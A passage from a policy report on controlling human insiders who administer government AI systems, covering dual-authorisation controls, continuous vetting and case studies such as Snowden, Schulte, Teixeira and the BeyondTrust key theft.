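| AC-3(2) | Two people approve chosen privileged commands | None | None |
| CM-5(4) | Two people approve changes to chosen parts of the system | None | None |
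| AU-9(5) | Two people approve moving or deleting audit records | None | High integrity only |
| CP-9(7) | Two people approve deleting backups | None | None |

The last four are the dual-authorisation enhancements. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft security standard for AI companies, reproduces NIST's text for AC-3(2) in full. Under AC-3(2), the agency decides which commands need two approvals, and the system must refuse to carry them out until two authorised people agree. NIST advises agencies to consider rotating the duty, so that two people have less opportunity to collude. It also tells them to weigh the danger of delay where public safety might depend on an immediate response.

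CP-9(7) requires two people to approve deleting or destroying a backup. This would obstruct a saboteur, but it would not apply to a thief who only copies a backup of an AI model's weights. An agency could cover copying under AC-3(2) by adding the copying commands to its list of commands that require two people's approval.

NIST includes none of the four dual-authorisation enhancements in any baseline, even for systems whose failure would do the most harm. This is consistent with its warning that the baselines do not address insider threats and that agencies facing them will probably need additional controls. The Committee on National Security Systems assumes that insider threats are present and gives this as its reason for many of its additions. For example, agencies must disable a high-risk individual's account within 30 minutes, and no account may have more than three sessions open at once.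 But the Committee added only one of the four dual-authorisation enhancements, AU-9(5), for systems that need high integrity.

An administrator on a national security system cannot lawfully make changes at will. The baselines require a formal approval process in which a cybersecurity representative has a vote. At the lower levels of integrity, this approval may be only a paperwork requirement. At the high level, the baselines also include CM-3(1), which requires software to block a change until the required approvals arrive. CM-5(4) would go further and require two authorised people to approve carrying out the change. Agencies may go further than the baselines, and supplementary sets of controls called overlays cover special cases such as classified information.

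Just-in-time access is also optional under both sets of baselines. The nearest equivalent is AC-2(6), which lets a system adjust someone's rights when her job changes or she works unusual hours, and revoke them immediately instead of waiting for her to log out. NIST's August 2025 revision of the catalogue focused on software updates and patches, and its list of changes includes none of the dual-authorisation controls (NIST, 2025).

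Federal zero-trust policies push agencies further towards temporary access. Under zero trust, a system checks every request for access, even one from inside the agency's own network. In January 2022 the White House budget office told civilian agencies to adopt login methods that resist phishing, such as hardware keys, by the end of September 2024. The Defense Department's strategy, published that November, set a target for the end of September 2027 that includes moving privileged users into a central access system, but left automated just-in-time approval to a later, more advanced stage. A military network could therefore meet the 2027 target while its administrators still held some rights longer than any one task required.

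### The theft of a key to Treasury's computers

An access system is an attractive target because it can open everything it protects. In December 2024 the U.S. Department of the Treasury (2024) told the Senate Banking Committee that an intruder had reached some of its workstations through a remote technical support service supplied by BeyondTrust, which TechTarget describes as a privileged access management vendor. The intruder had obtained a key that BeyondTrust used to secure the service. With that key, the intruder could override the service's security, take control of computers in the Treasury's Departmental Offices and read unclassified documents. The department attributed the attack to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

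The stolen item was an API key, a credential that one program uses to identify itself to another. The intruder used it to reset passwords within the support service, according to *BeyondTrust Discloses Data Breach Details* (2025), from the Western Australian government's security operations centre (WA SOC). The intruder therefore didn't need to trick a Treasury employee into revealing a password. The incident involved 17 of BeyondTrust's customers.

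BeyondTrust first noticed unusual activity at one customer on 2 December, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The key kept working for three more days, until BeyondTrust established that several customers were affected, suspended their services and revoked it. It notified the Treasury on 8 December. The key was a standing privilege, which customers buy access management products to eliminate, and it worked at many organisations. If BeyondTrust had used keys that expired after an hour, the thief would have had to keep stealing new ones, which might have been possible but would have created more chances of discovery.

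The attack came from outside, so it does not show how well such tools restrain a customer's own administrators. BeyondTrust said the breach affected only its remote-support service. The U.S. Department of the Treasury credited its detailed logs with helping the response, so recording sessions and logins had some value even after the access tool had failed. In a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website, lawmakers asked how much the department had known beforehand about weaknesses in its suppliers' software.

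The case does show that when an agency buys an access system, it also acquires new administrators. BeyondTrust's staff did not work for the Treasury, and probably few people at the Treasury thought of them as having power over its computers. But anyone at BeyondTrust who could use that key could have done what the intruder did.

### Who administers the access system?

The same problem exists inside the agency, because whoever maintains the access system can add herself to the list of approvers, write a rule that automatically approves her own requests, or extend a two-hour grant to a year. If she can also delete the recordings, the procedure for the full disk restrains everyone except her.

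The first remedy is separation of duties. NIST advises that the people who administer access controls should not also administer the audit records. For high-impact systems, its baseline requires agencies to keep a copy of those records on a physically separate system, so that an administrator who changes the approval rules leaves evidence that she cannot reach. AU-9(5) also requires two people to approve the deletion of that evidence. If an agency can use dual authorisation in only a few places, the access system is probably the best choice, because changes there are rare and each one can affect every server.

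But the software that enforces these rules runs on a server, which has its own administrators. Someone who controls that server can edit the list of approvers without going through the access system. In a rented data centre, that person may be an employee of the cloud provider. Adding a second access system to control the first leaves the same problem, because whoever controls the second system's server can bypass it too.

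An agency can stop this regress at a layer that no single person controls. It can keep the access system's master key in a hardware security module that works only when a quorum of people authorizes it, much as ICANN does with the internet's root key, and program the servers to accept only credentials the module has signed. An administrator who edits the list of approvers still cannot produce a valid credential. She could instead make the servers stop checking signatures, so the agency also has to control who can change their software. It can give that job to a different team or another company, whose staff would also need supervision.

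## What does continuous evaluation of cleared staff detect?

Governments keep checking on administrators because an agency still has to trust some of them, however it divides their powers. In the United States, anyone who works with classified information needs a security clearance, which an agency grants after investigating the person's past. For decades, investigators repeated the check every five years for a Top Secret clearance and every ten for a Secret one. Between investigations, the government relied on people to report their own arrests and debts, or on their colleagues to report them.

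### From ten-year reviews to automated checks

In September 2013 Aaron Alexis, who worked for a computer contractor, killed twelve people at the Washington Navy Yard. He had held a Secret clearance since 2008, and his next background investigation was not due until about 2018. Police had arrested him twice since 2008, and a few weeks before the attack he told officers in Rhode Island that he was hearing voices. His pass still let him into the building. Official reviews later recommended searching records automatically between investigations.

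The Director of National Intelligence made continuous evaluation government policy in January 2018 by issuing Security Executive Agent Directive 6, according to the Commerce Department's *Continuous Evaluation*. The Director's office (ODNI, 2020) lists seven categories of records that continuous evaluation covers: clearance status, terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, crime, credit, and commercial or public records.

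At first these checks supplemented the periodic reinvestigation. Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform programme that began the same year, set out to replace reinvestigation with continuous vetting, which lets an agency review someone's background at any time, as ODNI's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2024) explains. By October 2021 the Defense Department had enrolled all its roughly four million clearance holders, according to Federal Times' *All DoD security clearance holders are now subject to continuous vetting* (2021). The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs the main vetting service, stopped offering the old reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. People still have to update their questionnaires every five years.

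### What happens after an alert

Suppose a bank forecloses on an administrator's house. DCSA's software finds the foreclosure in public records and raises an alert. DCSA staff check that the record is about her and decide whether it deserves further investigation. If it does, investigators gather the facts, perhaps by asking her about the mortgage, and an adjudicator decides whether she should keep her clearance. DCSA's *Continuous Vetting* describes this sequence. The adjudicator can suspend or revoke the clearance, but DCSA also works with people to fix a problem before it grows.

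Under Directive 6, an alert from the software is only an investigative lead, and the agency that sponsored the clearance must determine whether it matters. DCSA also does this work for most people, since it makes 85 percent of the federal government's national security clearance decisions, according to DCSA's *Personnel Vetting* (2025).

The checks work best when another authority has already recorded what someone did. In 2021, DCSA's director told reporters about an employee wanted for attempted murder. Federal Times reported that the alert arrived five and a half years before the employee's next scheduled investigation.

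User activity monitoring, unlike continuous evaluation, tracks what people do on classified networks. In October 2011, after the Army analyst Chelsea Manning had given hundreds of thousands of documents to WikiLeaks, President Obama signed Executive Order 13587, which ordered agencies with such networks to set up insider-threat programmes. The standards that followed require agencies to do this monitoring. The software can record keystrokes, capture screens and follow files as they move, and it ties each action to a named user.

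Continuous vetting therefore mostly covers an administrator's life outside work, such as her gambling debts, while user activity monitoring covers what she does at her terminal, such as opening two hundred files at midnight. The two overlap because agencies can add their own checks to the standard ones. *Continuous Vetting vs. Continuous Evaluation*, a guide from a job board for cleared workers, gives user activity monitoring as an example of such an addition.

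### Who is enrolled, and what the alerts lead to

By June 2026, continuous vetting covered 78 percent of the people the government vets, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). People in national security positions are already enrolled. The council, which oversees the reform, expects to reach everyone by September 2028.

The gap matters for AI because many administrators of civilian systems have no clearance. Someone who runs a pensions agency's model probably holds what the government calls a non-sensitive public trust position, in which misconduct could damage confidence in the government but not national security. The council had planned to enroll everyone in such positions by September 2025, but only 54 percent were enrolled by June 2026.

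The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for the end of 2025 reported about 1.13 new actionable alerts per hundred people each quarter. DCSA vetted about 4.18 million people that year, so this rate would produce about 47,000 alerts a quarter. DCSA estimated that it now discovers problems three years earlier for high-risk positions and seven years earlier for moderate-risk ones. These estimates are plausible because, if problems arise at random times, a five-year reinvestigation cycle delays their discovery by two and a half years on average and a ten-year cycle by five, and the old reinvestigations often ran late.

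Other agencies seem to count alerts differently. The Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 in one quarter of 2026, ten times the estimate for everyone in DCSA's service, so the department presumably counts matches that DCSA would not call actionable. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the department rated 92 percent of its alerts low-risk and 2 percent high-risk, and took 13 days on average to review one.

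Investigating the alerts has become a bottleneck. DCSA's inventory of alerts that needed further investigation tripled in one quarter, from 9,000 to 27,000, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). Contractors complained in September that unresolved alerts were preventing employees from moving to new programmes. Some people with unresolved alerts were still working in trusted positions, ClearanceJobs reported, so a slow investigation can also leave a dishonest employee in place.

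Much less information is available about how the investigations end. DCSA told the contractors that it was still developing figures on how it manages and resolves alerts. Appeals against denied or revoked clearances give a rough idea of what the wider system catches. ClearanceJobs reported that money problems outnumbered all other issues combined in one year's 627 published cases. Many of those people were probably applying for a clearance for the first time, and debt does not show that someone is a spy.

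Even the basic statistics are unreliable. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, checked what seven agencies had reported to ODNI for one quarter of 2024. It rated 86 percent of the continuous vetting data inaccurate or incomplete. This doesn't mean that 86 percent of the alerts were wrong, but such poor records make it hard to judge whether the programme works.

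The computer system behind the reform is also years late. The Defense Department began building the National Background Investigation Services in 2016, after hackers broke into the previous systems, which held vetting files on more than 22 million people, and expected to finish in 2019. In *Personnel Vetting*, Czyz (2026) told Congress on GAO's behalf that the department had spent $2.4 billion on the new system and on keeping the old ones running by the end of the 2024 financial year, and that it plans to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. GAO now considers the cost estimate reliable, but not the schedule, which calls for completion in the 2027 financial year. The next stage of continuous vetting for national security staff depends on the system and is not due until 2028. The council rated its own progress on managing risk "Poor" in mid-2026, mainly because of delays in improving continuous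 vetting.

### Why most alerts concern innocent people

Malicious insiders are rare, so even an excellent test for them would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose 10 of 100,000 cleared employees are malicious insiders. A test catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else:

True alerts: 90% × 10 = 9

False alerts: 1% × 99,990 ≈ 1,000

Only 9 of about 1,009 alerts are correct. If each alert takes 40 hours to investigate, the agency needs about twenty full-time investigators for a year. Under that workload, they will probably close cases quickly, including some of the nine correct ones.

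If the agency applies the same test only to its 300 AI administrators, it can expect about three false alerts, which one investigator could examine thoroughly in three weeks.

| | 100,000 staff, 10 insiders | 300 administrators, insiders equally rare | 300 administrators, 1 insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected true alerts | 9 | 0.03 | 0.9 |
| Expected false alerts | 1,000 | 3 | 3 |
| Chance that an alert is correct | 0.9% | 0.9% | 23% |

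The middle column shows that testing a smaller group does not make the test more accurate. If insiders are as rare among administrators as among other staff, an alert about an administrator is still almost certainly false, and a manager who suspends everyone the test flags will nearly always suspend innocent people. Testing fewer people only makes it practical to check whether each alert is true. An alert is more informative if foreign services or factions target administrators in particular, as in the last column.

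ODNI says the programme covers everyone, rather than concentrating on people with privileged access, because past leaks show that anyone, at any level of access, can be a threat. This justifies inexpensive automated checks on the whole workforce. But skilled investigators' time is scarce, and the arithmetic supports spending more of it on the few people who could copy a model's weights. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) likewise calls for vetting adapted to people with access to sensitive AI capabilities.

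The 90 percent is also generous. At the actual rate of 1.13 alerts per hundred people, 300 administrators would produce three or four alerts a quarter, close to the number in the example. But these alerts identify real debts and arrests, and nobody has published an estimate of how many malicious insiders have such a debt or arrest. If one in ten does, checks on the whole workforce would flag one of the ten insiders, along with a thousand other people.

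### Jack Teixeira

Jack Teixeira maintained classified computer networks for the Massachusetts Air National Guard, which gave him access to the Pentagon's Top Secret intelligence network, though he had no need to read the intelligence on it. He began posting secrets to a chat group on Discord, a social media platform, as early as February 2022, according to the FBI assessment in the Air Force Inspector General's *Report of Investigation (S9691)* (2023). At first he posted them as text. He later took documents home and photographed them because he worried that someone at work would notice him copying.

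The Defense Department had finished enrolling its clearance holders in continuous vetting four months before the leaks began, so its automated checks should have covered him. But those checks look for events such as debts, arrests and border crossings, and posting secrets to friends online produces none of these. His original background check had found some negative information, which the adjudicators judged too minor to deny him a clearance. They did not share it with his unit, which might otherwise have reacted faster to his later conduct.

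His colleagues did notice him reading intelligence, and in the summer of 2022 one told his supervisor, who wrote nothing down. In September a colleague caught him taking notes from it. His superiors told him to shred the note, but nobody read it first or checked that he had destroyed it. In October he asked such detailed questions at a briefing that his superiors ordered him to stop his "deep dives", and in January 2023 a colleague found him reading intelligence again. The unit told security officials only after that, and it gave them a heavily toned-down account.

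The Air Force Inspector General concluded that three people had deliberately failed to report what they knew. Members of the unit feared that security officials might "overreact". A full report would probably have ended Teixeira's access and shortened the leaks by several months.

The unit's technical monitoring was no better. The unit had no controls on printing, and members of the three-person night crew could spend hours alone in other parts of the building, so anyone on that shift could print large numbers of secret documents unnoticed. The network kept logs, which recorded Teixeira searching for the word "leak" on the day the press first reported the disclosures, according to an FBI affidavit. By then, investigators were reconstructing what he had done.

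The government found Jack Teixeira because the documents he shared had spread from his chat group across the internet. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, more than a year after he started sharing them. CBS News reported that the Air National Guard disciplined 15 people. In November 2024, a judge sentenced Teixeira to 15 years in prison.

His superiors had enough information to stop him but lacked the will to report it. They also partly lacked a clear rule about whom to tell, since some members of the unit thought informing a supervisor was enough. An agency that asks AI administrators to watch one another needs to give them someone outside the team to report to.

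### Nathan Laatsch

The second case involves Nathan Laatsch, who joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 2019 and worked as a data scientist and information-security specialist in its Insider Threat Division, according to Good Morning America's *Intelligence agency IT specialist charged with attempting to provide classified information*. He held a Top Secret clearance. In May 2025 the FBI arrested him for allegedly trying to give secrets to a foreign government.

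Prosecutors allege that Laatsch offered military intelligence to an undercover FBI agent he took for a foreign official, and hoped for citizenship in return. Over several weeks he allegedly transcribed classified material at his desk and carried it out of the office, and he later delivered a thumb drive. SC Media's *DIA IT specialist charged in espionage attempt* reported that he explained he did not share the Trump administration's values.

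Laatsch's work computer was on a kind of network that agencies must monitor, and his clearance put him under continuous vetting. But software that records everything he opens cannot detect him writing on a notepad, and opening the files may have looked like part of his job. He would also have known better than most employees what the monitors look for. The FBI began its operation in March 2025 after a tip about someone offering secrets, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *U.S. Government Employee Arrested for Attempting to Provide Classified Information* (2025). The public account does not attribute the operation to any alert from vetting or monitoring.

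Both men allegedly copied text by hand, which would be impractical for model weights. A large model's weights fill hundreds of gigabytes or more, so a thief has to move them over a network or onto a storage device, which monitoring software is much more likely to detect than hand copying. A saboteur would be harder to catch, because a change that disables a filter may be a single line that looks like routine maintenance.

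### Money, crime and belief

Financial checks can help catch a spy like John Walker, who was struggling to pay for a bar he had bought when he began selling the Navy's keys. They are far less useful against people who act on their beliefs. Laatsch's alleged motive was political, and political opinions do not appear in court records. Someone who joins a faction inside the government may have excellent credit and no criminal convictions. If the other members are also officials, even a check on foreign contacts and travel will find nothing.

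An agency could try to fill this gap by monitoring beliefs, for example by searching employees' social media posts for signs of disloyalty. Civil libertarians object that this punishes lawful opinion. The First Amendment protects political speech, and the Privacy Act of 1974 restricts the records agencies may keep of how people exercise that right. In a similar effort, President Truman's loyalty programme of 1947, investigators asked civil servants about their reading and their friends, and many who had done nothing wrong lost their jobs or resigned. Employees who expect such questions may also avoid talking openly to colleagues, who then miss the real warning signs.

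Monitoring beliefs would also produce many false alerts. If 40 percent of 100,000 employees disapprove of the president, a test for disapproval would flag about 40,000 people, of whom at most ten are malicious insiders. A test for extreme views would flag fewer people, but someone would have to define "extreme", and a leader could use that definition to revoke dissenters' clearances.

Defenders of continuous vetting reply that it checks records of conduct, not beliefs. People consent to the checks when they apply for a clearance, and a human investigates before anyone loses one. According to ODNI's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2021), the office's system also discards the records its searches return after delivering them to the agency concerned, but keeps the data needed for audits and for assessing the programme.

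The defence that continuous evaluation leaves beliefs alone holds up fairly well for automated checks of court and credit files. It is weaker for user activity monitoring, which can capture whatever an employee types at work, including a complaint about the president to a friend. A programme that leaves beliefs alone will also not discover a faction until one of its members does something. An agency can avoid much of this dispute by monitoring what AI administrators do to the model, since an unapproved copy of the weights is equally suspicious whatever the politics of the person who made it.

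## How have these practices fared against determined insiders?

Edward Snowden was a system administrator who worked for contractors at a National Security Agency (NSA) site in Hawaii. Between August 2012 and May 2013 he took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents from the agency's systems, according to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). That figure is the government's estimate of what he copied, and the journalists he met in Hong Kong received far fewer documents. The NSA discovered the leak when newspapers began publishing the documents in June 2013, after he had left the country.

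Snowden's job gave him standing privilege on the systems he ran, and he may also have used other people's access. In early 2014 the NSA told Congress that a civilian colleague had typed his password into Snowden's computer at Snowden's request, which gave access to material that Snowden's own account could not reach. Snowden has denied tricking colleagues out of their passwords.

### What became of the two-person rule

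In June 2013 the NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, told Congress that the agency would introduce a two-person rule for its roughly 1,000 system administrators. In August he said it would also cut their number by about 90 percent, mostly by automating their work. These plans became part of a programme called Secure the Net, which eventually included 40 measures to tighten control of the agency's computers and data and to supervise its staff more closely. The deadline was June 2015, and that month the NSA told the intelligence committees of both houses of Congress that it had completed 34 of the 40.

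The rule the NSA put into practice was narrower than the announcement suggested. Its two-person access measure controlled entry to data centres and machine rooms. Two-stage authentication made administrators prove their identity in two ways when they logged in, which one person can do alone. Neither measure would have required a colleague to approve what Snowden copied, since he worked over the network from his desk. The government has blacked out the descriptions of most of the other measures, and one of them may have covered administrators' commands.

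### The 2016 audit

Congress ordered the Defense Department's inspector general to check whether the NSA had fixed the weaknesses that Snowden used. Between January and July 2016, auditors examined seven of the 40 measures, choosing those they thought posed the highest risk. They visited the NSA's headquarters in Maryland, its centre in Texas, its Utah Data Center, and a research laboratory at North Carolina State University. They did not pick the sites at random, so their results can't be generalised to the whole agency.

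The auditors concluded that the NSA had carried out two of the seven measures effectively. It had adopted a new model of system administration, which sorts administrators into three tiers and gives each tier only the rights its tasks require. It had also assessed the number of system administrators and removed elevated rights from people who did not need them.

Two-person access was only partly in place. Staff followed a consistent process for deciding who could enter the data centres and machine rooms, but in Texas, Utah and North Carolina the auditors found unlocked server racks and other unsecured equipment inside. The NSA had no guidance on managing the keys, and the auditors thought it supervised people in the rooms too loosely. A data hall can be as large as a supermarket, so two people who enter together may end up working in different aisles, where only a locked rack would keep either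 of them from the disks.

The NSA also had not fully implemented two-stage authentication. It started with the administrators it considered highest-risk, but officials told the auditors that they had no formal process for identifying them. Some high-risk administrators still logged in without the extra check.

The NSA had not completed any of the remaining three measures. It had not fully installed the technology for monitoring privileged users' activity, which might have made up for some of the gaps in the machine rooms. It had also failed to reduce the number of privileged users or data transfer agents, the staff allowed to use removable media such as USB drives to move data on or off a system.

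### Counting the administrators

The NSA could not show that it had reduced the number of privileged users or data transfer agents because it did not know how many it had in 2013. Officials had listed the privileged users by hand in a spreadsheet, which they no longer had when the auditors asked for it. The list of data transfer agents had become corrupted in the months before Snowden's disclosures. The journalist Marcy Wheeler, quoted in Schneier's *NSA Insider Security Post-Snowden*, suggested that either officials had lost the lists or never really had them, or an adversary had destroyed them to hide who else could take documents out. Wheeler offered no evidence of sabotage, and carelessness seems more likely. In either case, investigators looking for another insider like Snowden had no reliable list of people to investigate.

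The NSA then tried to start again by withdrawing elevated rights from a group of users between July and September 2013 and making them email a justification to get the rights back. Its deputy chief information officer said it had chosen the group arbitrarily. Other privileged users kept their rights. The agency recorded that it had finished reducing the number of privileged users in July 2013, the month this exercise began.

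It was stricter with the data transfer agents, and in January 2014 it required all of them to reapply. Officials compared the number of applications with their own unsupported estimate of how many agents there had been before, called the difference a reduction, and recorded the measure as complete in March.

With this method, officials can report a cut when the number of people with access has risen. Suppose they guess that 1,000 people used to have the right to move data, and 700 apply to keep it. They would report a 30 percent cut even if the true earlier number was 650.

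The number of data transfer agents rose in the year after the re-enrolment, and the number of privileged users was still rising in May 2016. Some growth was to be expected, as people who had lost access found that they needed it. The government has redacted the figures, so outsiders cannot tell how large the increases were or whether the totals ever passed their level in Snowden's time. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General argued that the NSA should have used the re-enrolment to establish a baseline and then reduced the numbers from there.

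The auditors blamed these failures on the lack of a plan. The deputy chief information officer told them that the NSA had been "more concerned with taking an action than assessing specific risks". The agency did not assess the risks to its systems until April 2016, when most of the measures were supposedly finished. In some cases officials wrote the internal report on a measure only after they had declared it complete. The 34 measures reported to Congress in 2015 as complete therefore included some that were only partly done.

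### The NSA's defence

Gregory Smithberger, the NSA's chief information officer, replied that the agency regarded its progress as "a good news story". He argued that it had acted fast after an unforeseen breach, while its missions changed daily and new policies pushed intelligence agencies to share more with each other. He considered the June 2015 deadline unrealistic. He also objected that the auditors seemed to expect the NSA to eliminate insider risk, which no agency can do, and said its safety depended on many layers of defence rather than any one measure.

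The auditors agreed that the NSA had reduced some of the risk and that nobody could eliminate all of it, but they did not change their findings. According to Government Executive's *NSA Still Vulnerable to Insider Threats, Watchdog Found*, they recommended that the NSA manage the rack keys properly, use two-stage authentication more widely and automatically monitor all administrators. The NSA accepted every recommendation, but the auditors complained that its plan for two-stage authentication still left out some administrators. When a redacted copy of the audit came out in June 2017, the agency defended itself again. In a statement quoted in FCW's *Watchdog*, it described its networks as among the most complicated in the world and pointed to several years of security improvements.

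As Smithberger argued, a layered defence can survive the failure of one layer, but only if the other layers work. At the NSA, the locks, the logins and the monitoring were all incomplete at the same time. The agency's haste in 2013 is easier to excuse than its claims to have completed these measures, because an agency stops working on a measure it believes is finished.

### Did the NSA ever fix two-person access?

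The NSA's inspector general kept finding problems with two-person access for years after the audit. A report from the office covering October 2018 to March 2019 criticised the agency for not properly protecting data centres and equipment rooms with two-person controls, according to Defense One's *The NSA Is Behind Schedule on Surveillance-Abuse Controls* (2019). The finding was still outstanding in the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2020) for April to September 2020. Burgess (2022) noted it again in *NSA OIG Report Card to Congress Highlights Insider Threat Program Issues*, and it appeared in the office's *Semiannual Report to Congress* for both March and September 2022.

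The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2023), which covers October 2022 to March 2023, lists open recommendations only by date and reference number, so a reader cannot tell whether the two-person finding is among them. One open entry is dated 19 June 2015, the same day as an audit of server security that the Defense Department's auditors later cited. If the entry comes from that audit, which the matching date suggests but does not prove, the NSA had left at least one recommendation about its servers open for almost eight years.

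The repeated finding reveals little about whether the NSA improved, because the inspector general used nearly the same sentence each time and never gave the number of sites that failed. The NSA could have fixed most of them without any change in the wording. Individual inspections had mixed results. In 2020 inspectors praised how staff at Menwith Hill, a base in northern England, managed access to machine rooms. In 2022, at the NSA's office serving two American military commands, they found unsecured equipment racks and staff acting as unofficial managers of the equipment space. That same year, the inspector general rated the agency's management of identities and access at level three of five, which means that staff applied the policies consistently.

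The same reports show how ordinary lapses can undo controls on administrators. In 2021 inspectors noticed that eleven NSA systems did not appear to be sending records to the agency's central auditing system. One had sent nothing for about 18 months, and roughly six months of its records no longer existed anywhere. The auditing system helps the NSA check that its staff obey privacy law, but monitoring of administrators could fail in the same way. A reviewer who sees no suspicious records may not realise that there are no records at all. In another case, a senior executive gave an assistant the passwords to a classified account so that the assistant could handle paperwork. The arrangement was apparently innocent, but the logs attributed the assistant's actions to the executive.

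### Joshua Schulte

Joshua Schulte wrote software for the CIA unit that built hacking tools, and he was also an administrator of the network it used. In the spring of 2016, after he feuded with a colleague, managers moved him to another branch and took away some of his access rights. He restored his own access to one project. Managers warned him in writing not to do so again and tried to remove his administrator access to the network, but they missed one of his routes into the servers.

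On 20 April 2016 he used that route to recover his old rights, copied backups of the unit's archive and deleted logs of his activity. He sent the files to WikiLeaks, which began publishing them as Vault 7 in March 2017. A jury convicted him in July 2022. In February 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison for these and other crimes, including possession of child sexual abuse images.

The theft took one evening, and the CIA did not notice it for almost eleven months. In October 2017 an internal CIA task force reported that users of the network had shared administrator passwords, that the network had no effective controls on removable media, and that nobody was monitoring users' activity. The task force could say only that Schulte had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. It admitted that the CIA might still not have known about the theft if he had given the files to a foreign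 government and nobody had published them.

Schulte's managers understood that he was a risk and acted on it, which Jack Teixeira's superiors largely failed to do. But Schulte's managers made the mistake of withdrawing his access piece by piece while he stayed at work and knew the network better than they did. Just-in-time access would have made it easier to withdraw his access, because he would have had few permanent rights. Two-person approval for deleting backups would not have stopped him, because he only copied them.

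### Harold Martin

The FBI arrested Harold Martin on 27 August 2016, two days before the Defense Department's auditors issued their findings on the NSA. Martin had held a security clearance since 1993 and had worked for at least seven contractors, some of which placed him at the NSA. Agents found classified papers and storage devices in his house, his car and an unlocked garden shed. Prosecutors estimated that he had about 50 terabytes of data, not all of it classified.

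He had been taking material home since the late 1990s. His indictment listed NSA documents dated 2014, so he apparently kept removing them while the agency was carrying out its reforms. He didn't have to defeat a sophisticated control, because he had permission to read many of the documents and nobody searched him reliably enough on the way out to find what he was carrying. Two-person access to server rooms does not prevent someone from carrying paper documents out of an office.

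The government found Martin through messages on Twitter. A court opinion on the search of his house says an account linked to him sent them in August 2016, shortly before a group called the Shadow Brokers began offering stolen NSA hacking tools for sale. Press reports identified the recipients as researchers at Kaspersky Lab, a Russian security company, which alerted the NSA. Prosecutors never showed that Martin had given secrets to anyone, and his lawyers described him as a compulsive hoarder. He pleaded guilty to one count of keeping national defence information, and in July 2019 a judge sentenced him to nine years.

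Repeated investigations renewed Martin's clearance for two decades, despite public records of a tax debt and a drink-driving case. More frequent checks would have found those records sooner, but nothing in them suggested that he was hoarding secret papers at home.

### Peter Williams

Peter Williams was general manager of Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris that develops exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). He had earlier worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency, according to *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* (Uren, 2025). Between 2022 and 2025 he stole at least eight exploits or exploit components and sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker that claims to supply buyers outside NATO, including the Russian government.

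Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets, according to CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits*. In early 2026 he was sentenced to 87 months in prison. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager of U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* also reports three years of supervised release and the forfeiture of $1.3 million, cryptocurrency, a house and luxury goods. Williams admitted that the thefts had cost his employer about $35 million, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months for selling stolen cyber-exploit trade secrets*.

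Court documents describe a secure network at Trenchant, separate from the internet, with restricted access and multi-factor logins. But Williams had "super user" rights, which let him see all the data on the network and the logs of everyone's activity, and he carried the exploits out on a portable drive. When the company learned in October 2024 that an outside broker had one of its products, it put Williams in charge of the internal investigation. He kept selling exploits during the investigation. The FBI confronted him in the summer of 2025, and he confessed.

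Separation of duties would have made what Williams did much harder. The Department of Justice stressed that he had "exploited his senior role". His seniority gave him the access, and it meant that employees who noticed something odd would probably have reported it to him.

### Insiders who were stopped or quickly found

Published cases of insiders being stopped in time are much harder to find. One of the best comes from Fannie Mae, the mortgage company that Congress created. Rajendrasinh Makwana, a contractor with administrator rights on its servers, lost his job there in October 2008. Before he left, he hid malicious code in a routine program and set it to erase data on about 4,000 servers at the end of January. Five days later another engineer came across the code, and the company removed it. Makwana was sentenced to 41 months in prison.

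A second person prevented a disaster in this case by luck, since no rule required anyone to read the program. The delay Makwana built in also gave the company three months to find the code.

Logging helped the government quickly identify Reality Winner, an NSA contractor who leaked a classified report on Russian hacking. In May 2017 she printed the report and mailed it to a news website, whose reporters showed a copy to officials. The agency's records showed that six people had printed the report and that one of them, Winner, had been in contact with the website. The FBI arrested her within days. The reporters already had the document by then, so the logs did not prevent the leak, though they helped to convict her and perhaps to discourage others.

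| Insider | Weakness in the controls | How long it lasted | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edward Snowden, NSA contractor | Standing privilege, and no second person to approve copying | About nine months | Newspapers published the documents |
| Joshua Schulte, CIA | Shared passwords, no activity monitoring, incomplete removal of his rights | One evening, unnoticed for almost eleven months | WikiLeaks published the files |
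| Harold Martin, NSA contractor | Weak checks on papers and devices leaving the building | About twenty years | Messages to outsiders |
| Peter Williams, Trenchant | He had full access, could see the logs and led the investigation | About three years | A product turned up with an outside broker |
| Reality Winner, NSA contractor | Nothing stopped her from printing the report and carrying it out | Less than a month | Reporters showed officials a copy, and print logs identified her |
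| Rajendrasinh Makwana, Fannie Mae contractor | No required review of his changes | Five days | A colleague happened to find the code |

### Why the known cases are a biased sample

The table would give much the same impression, that controls usually fail, even if they usually worked. People who considered stealing secrets but decided the risk was too great do not appear in court records. Most of those an agency stops early do not appear either, because the agency can revoke their clearance or dismiss them without going to court, and it has good reasons not to reveal how it found out.

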